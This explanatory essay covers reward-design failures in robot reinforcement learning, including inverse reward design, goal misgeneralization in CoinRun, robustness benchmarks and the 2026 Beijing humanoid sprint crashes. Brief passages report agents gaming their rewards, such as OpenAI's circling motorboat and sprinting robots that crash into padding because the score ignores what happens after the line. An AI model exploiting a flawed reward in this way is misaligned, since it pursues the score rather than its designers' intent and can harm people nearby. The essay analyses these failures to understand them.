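A reward that works in the environments its designer considered can fail in a new one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery-style robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer trains a classifier to recognise grass and dirt, and writes a reward based on its output. If the robot then encounters lava, which the classifier was not trained on, the classifier returns a meaningless label, the reward gives that label an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in. All three faults occur here, because the new environment makes the perception fail and the failed perception makes the reward wrong.

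Their remedy, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence that applies only to the training environment. If w stands for the weights of a possible true reward, its probability given the written reward is:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ) / Z(w)

The vector φ counts each feature, such as steps on grass or dirt, that the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in training. β is the designer's assumed skill, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero. A true reward that penalises lava heavily therefore explains the designer's choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot becomes fairly sure about grass but stays unsure about lava.

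The robot may still cross the lava even if it is uncertain about the reward there. Suppose it loses 1 point per step, the short route takes 5 steps with 2 of them on lava, and the long route takes 9 steps on dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava step being worth an extra −10, 0 or +10 points. The short route then scores −25, −5 or +15, for an average of −5, and the long route always scores −9. A robot that maximises the average score crosses the lava, while one that plans for the worst case takes the long route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their method with cautious planning.

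The same reasoning can deal with sensors that stop agreeing. In one test world from "Inverse Reward Design", two sensors always agree during training, and the written reward happens to use only one of them. In the test, one sensor classifies some cells as a target and the other classifies them as grass. A robot that takes the reward literally goes to these cells, but one using inverse reward design goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

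Exact calculation is infeasible even in these small grid worlds, because Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. The method also needs to know which environments the designer had in mind. A robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will avoid a harmless puddle as carefully as lava, which could make it nearly useless in a varied environment.

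### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal after training on a correct reward. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point whenever it reaches its charging dock, and every dock in the training warehouse has a green lamp above it. Driving to the dock and driving to the green lamp earn the same reward there, so training can teach the robot either goal. In a new warehouse with green emergency exit signs, the robot may avoid every shelf and forklift but drive to an exit instead of its dock.

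This is goal misgeneralization. If the robot had simply lost skill, it would get stuck or hit a shelf. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained program still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

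This looks like reward misspecification to an observer, because in both cases a competent machine does something nobody wanted. Engineers can tell the two apart by scoring the new behaviour with the training reward. The robot at the exit sign scores 0, so the reward was right and the policy learned something else. OpenAI's circling motorboat scored higher than human players, so its reward was wrong.

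The distinction affects the repair. Rewriting the formula won't help the warehouse robot, but training it in some warehouses without lamps, or with lamps in other places, probably would. However, the check is not always possible, because a reward that uses exact positions from a simulator may be impossible to compute on the real machine. The lava robot's reward has a value on lava, but that value is arbitrary.

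### Several faults tested on the same controller

Because the faults interact, the best evidence on which does most harm comes from studies that apply several of them to one controller. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) compared four learning algorithms on a simulated cart that balances a pole, under three kinds of disturbance: a force that tapped the top of the pole, an error in the force on the cart, and an error in the observed position, angle and speeds. Each came in several forms, including random noise, a lasting step, a two-step pulse and a repeating wave.

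The controllers generally coped with errors in their actions, but disturbances to the dynamics and the observations often caused large, sudden losses of reward. The form of the error mattered as much as where it occurred. Even a very large two-step pulse in the observations had no effect, presumably because the controller could recover once the pulse ended, but a wave that kept distorting the observations soon reduced the reward to zero for all four algorithms.

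Two of the algorithms had trained against an adversary that pushed the cart, but PPO, which had not, was the most robust overall. Adding random noise during PPO's training rarely helped either, and adding observation noise cut the reward to almost nothing. In the car, drone and ant tasks described earlier, by contrast, training with random sensor errors usually gave good protection with little loss of performance. Glossop suggests that the network may have been too small to learn both the cart and the noise, but didn't test this.

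The scoring was also flawed. It averaged over the length of each run, so one algorithm sometimes scored higher than the others because it dropped the pole sooner.

Zhang and colleagues found a different ranking in their laser navigation task, where action errors did more harm than sensor errors "at matched levels". But matched levels hardly meant equal disturbance, because a 5% sensor error added random scatter with that spread to every reading, while a 5% action error made the robot take a completely random action one time in twenty. The noise was also present in both training and testing, so the results measure how well the robot learned under noise, whereas most of Glossop's tests introduced the disturbance only after training.

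A third ranking comes from tests of language-model agents, which Liu and colleagues cite in comparing such agents with robots. Disturbances to the reward did the most damage in these tests. The agents were choosing software tools, however, and the reward disturbances included misleading tool names and hidden fees, which have no obvious counterpart in a braking system.

Changes in dynamics alone can severely reduce performance. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, trained a policy for a simulated one-legged hopping robot on recorded data. When they altered the robot's movement, the policy lost 40.9% of its performance at the medium setting and 72.4% at the hard one. With only a tenth of the data from the target robot, the losses were larger at every setting. These percentages can't show that dynamics matter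 more than sensors or rewards, because a "hard" change in dynamics has no equivalent in either.

### Why there is no general ranking

Ranking the faults by harm requires a common scale, and they don't have one. Nobody can say how many newtons of force on a cart are equivalent to an error of one radian in the angle of its pole, or to a missing term in its reward. Expressing each error as a percentage doesn't solve this, because real faults differ in size. For the braking car, a distance reading 1% too long and brakes 1% too weak each reduce the margin by about 0.35 m, but a wet road can reduce braking by a third, and fog can hide the obstacle from the sensor completely.

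The order can also change with the operating conditions. The table shows how much further from the obstacle the car would have to start braking to make up for each of the two small errors in the opening example.

| Speed | Reading 1.5 m too long | Deceleration of 5.8 instead of 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.29 m |
| 20 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.15 m |
| 40 m/s | 1.5 m | 4.60 m |

The sensor error does more harm below about 23 m/s, and the weak brakes do more harm above that speed. So which fault is worse in the same car would depend on whether it is driving in a town or on a motorway.

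The harm also depends on whether the controller can perceive the error. Qiao and colleagues use the fact that planning for the worst dynamics within a given distance is equivalent to planning for the worst displacement of the next state, which makes an error in the dynamics look much like an error in the observation. But a drone that a gust pushes 2 m toward a wall can measure its new position and steer back, whereas it can't detect that its position reading is wrong by 2 m. For errors of equal size, the sensor error is therefore more dangerous, unless the drone is already using all its power and can't steer back from the gust.

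Which fault appears most harmful can also depend on the measure used. Glossop and Zhang and colleagues compared how well the controllers did their tasks, not how often they broke a safety limit. In the corridor task described earlier, the most dangerous sensor errors raised the car's reward, so a ranking by lost reward would have put them last.

Engineers can still rank the faults for a particular machine in a particular setting. To do so, they need to estimate how large each error is likely to be and how often it occurs, then test the errors separately and together. The ranking applies to the machine, speed and safety limit used in those tests.

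### The August 2026 crash in Beijing

Assigning a cause after an accident is harder, because outsiders rarely have the data. On 20 August 2026, a video spread online of a humanoid robot breaking at the waist after a practice sprint in Beijing, two days before the second World Humanoid Robot Games. Press accounts differ even on what happened. Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, reports that a Unitree H1 veered off course near the finish and hit equipment beside the track. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, reports that the robot ran at full speed well past the finish line, hit a padded wall, stumbled backwards and fell in a shower of sparks.

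Landymore could not independently confirm the video, although footage from several angles suggested it was real. The same article describes another practice run, in which Unitree's new "Superman" robot hit an electrical box, so some accounts may have mixed up the two crashes.

The difference matters for the diagnosis because a robot that veers sideways may have lost its balance or misjudged its position. One that runs straight into a wall may have detected the finish line too late, been unable to slow down without falling, or had no incentive to slow down. Mullick reports no cause, no statement from Unitree and nothing about how the controller worked. As with the two thrashing humanoids of 2025, it isn't clear that reinforcement learning was involved.

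Robots also ran into the wall after the 100-metre final on 26 August, which the winner finished in 8.64 seconds. *人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (人民網日本語版, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, 2026) explains why, citing the news agency Xinhua. A sprinting robot leans far forward and would fall if it braked hard, so its program prioritises balance over slowing down. It starts to slow only when its sensors detect the finish line, whereas a human sprinter prepares one or two seconds earlier. Under the rules, a robot's time is measured at the line, and there is no penalty for hitting the padding behind it.

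At the winner's average speed of 11.6 m/s, a robot that detected the line 0.3 seconds late would travel 3.5 m before it began to brake. If it could slow by 3 m/s² without falling, it would need another 22 m to stop. Late perception, the physics of braking and a score that excludes what happens after the line all contribute, so each side in the dispute over which fault comes first could cite this case as support. According to the article, the organisers' padding even made hitting the wall an acceptable way to stop. On that view, the crashes were not malfunctions, because the robots in the final did what the competition rewarded.

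None of this shows what happened in the practice run six days earlier. Engineers' comments after the Games were also general. Li Delong, who works on motion control at Unitree, said in Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) that success on the obstacle course depends on perception, decision-making, motion control and reliable hardware together. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree did not respond to questions when its H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed side flip that October.

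A log of the robot's sensor readings and commands would narrow the possibilities. If the robot ran straight into the wall and the log shows it detected the line late, perception was at fault. If it detected the line in time and tried to brake but barely slowed, its designers' assumptions about its dynamics were probably wrong. If it detected the line and never tried to brake, the cause was the reward or what the policy learned from it. Yet even a complete log may not single out one cause. The braking car with both small errors would have avoided its collision if engineers had corrected the sensor, restored the brakes or trained the car to brake one metre earlier.
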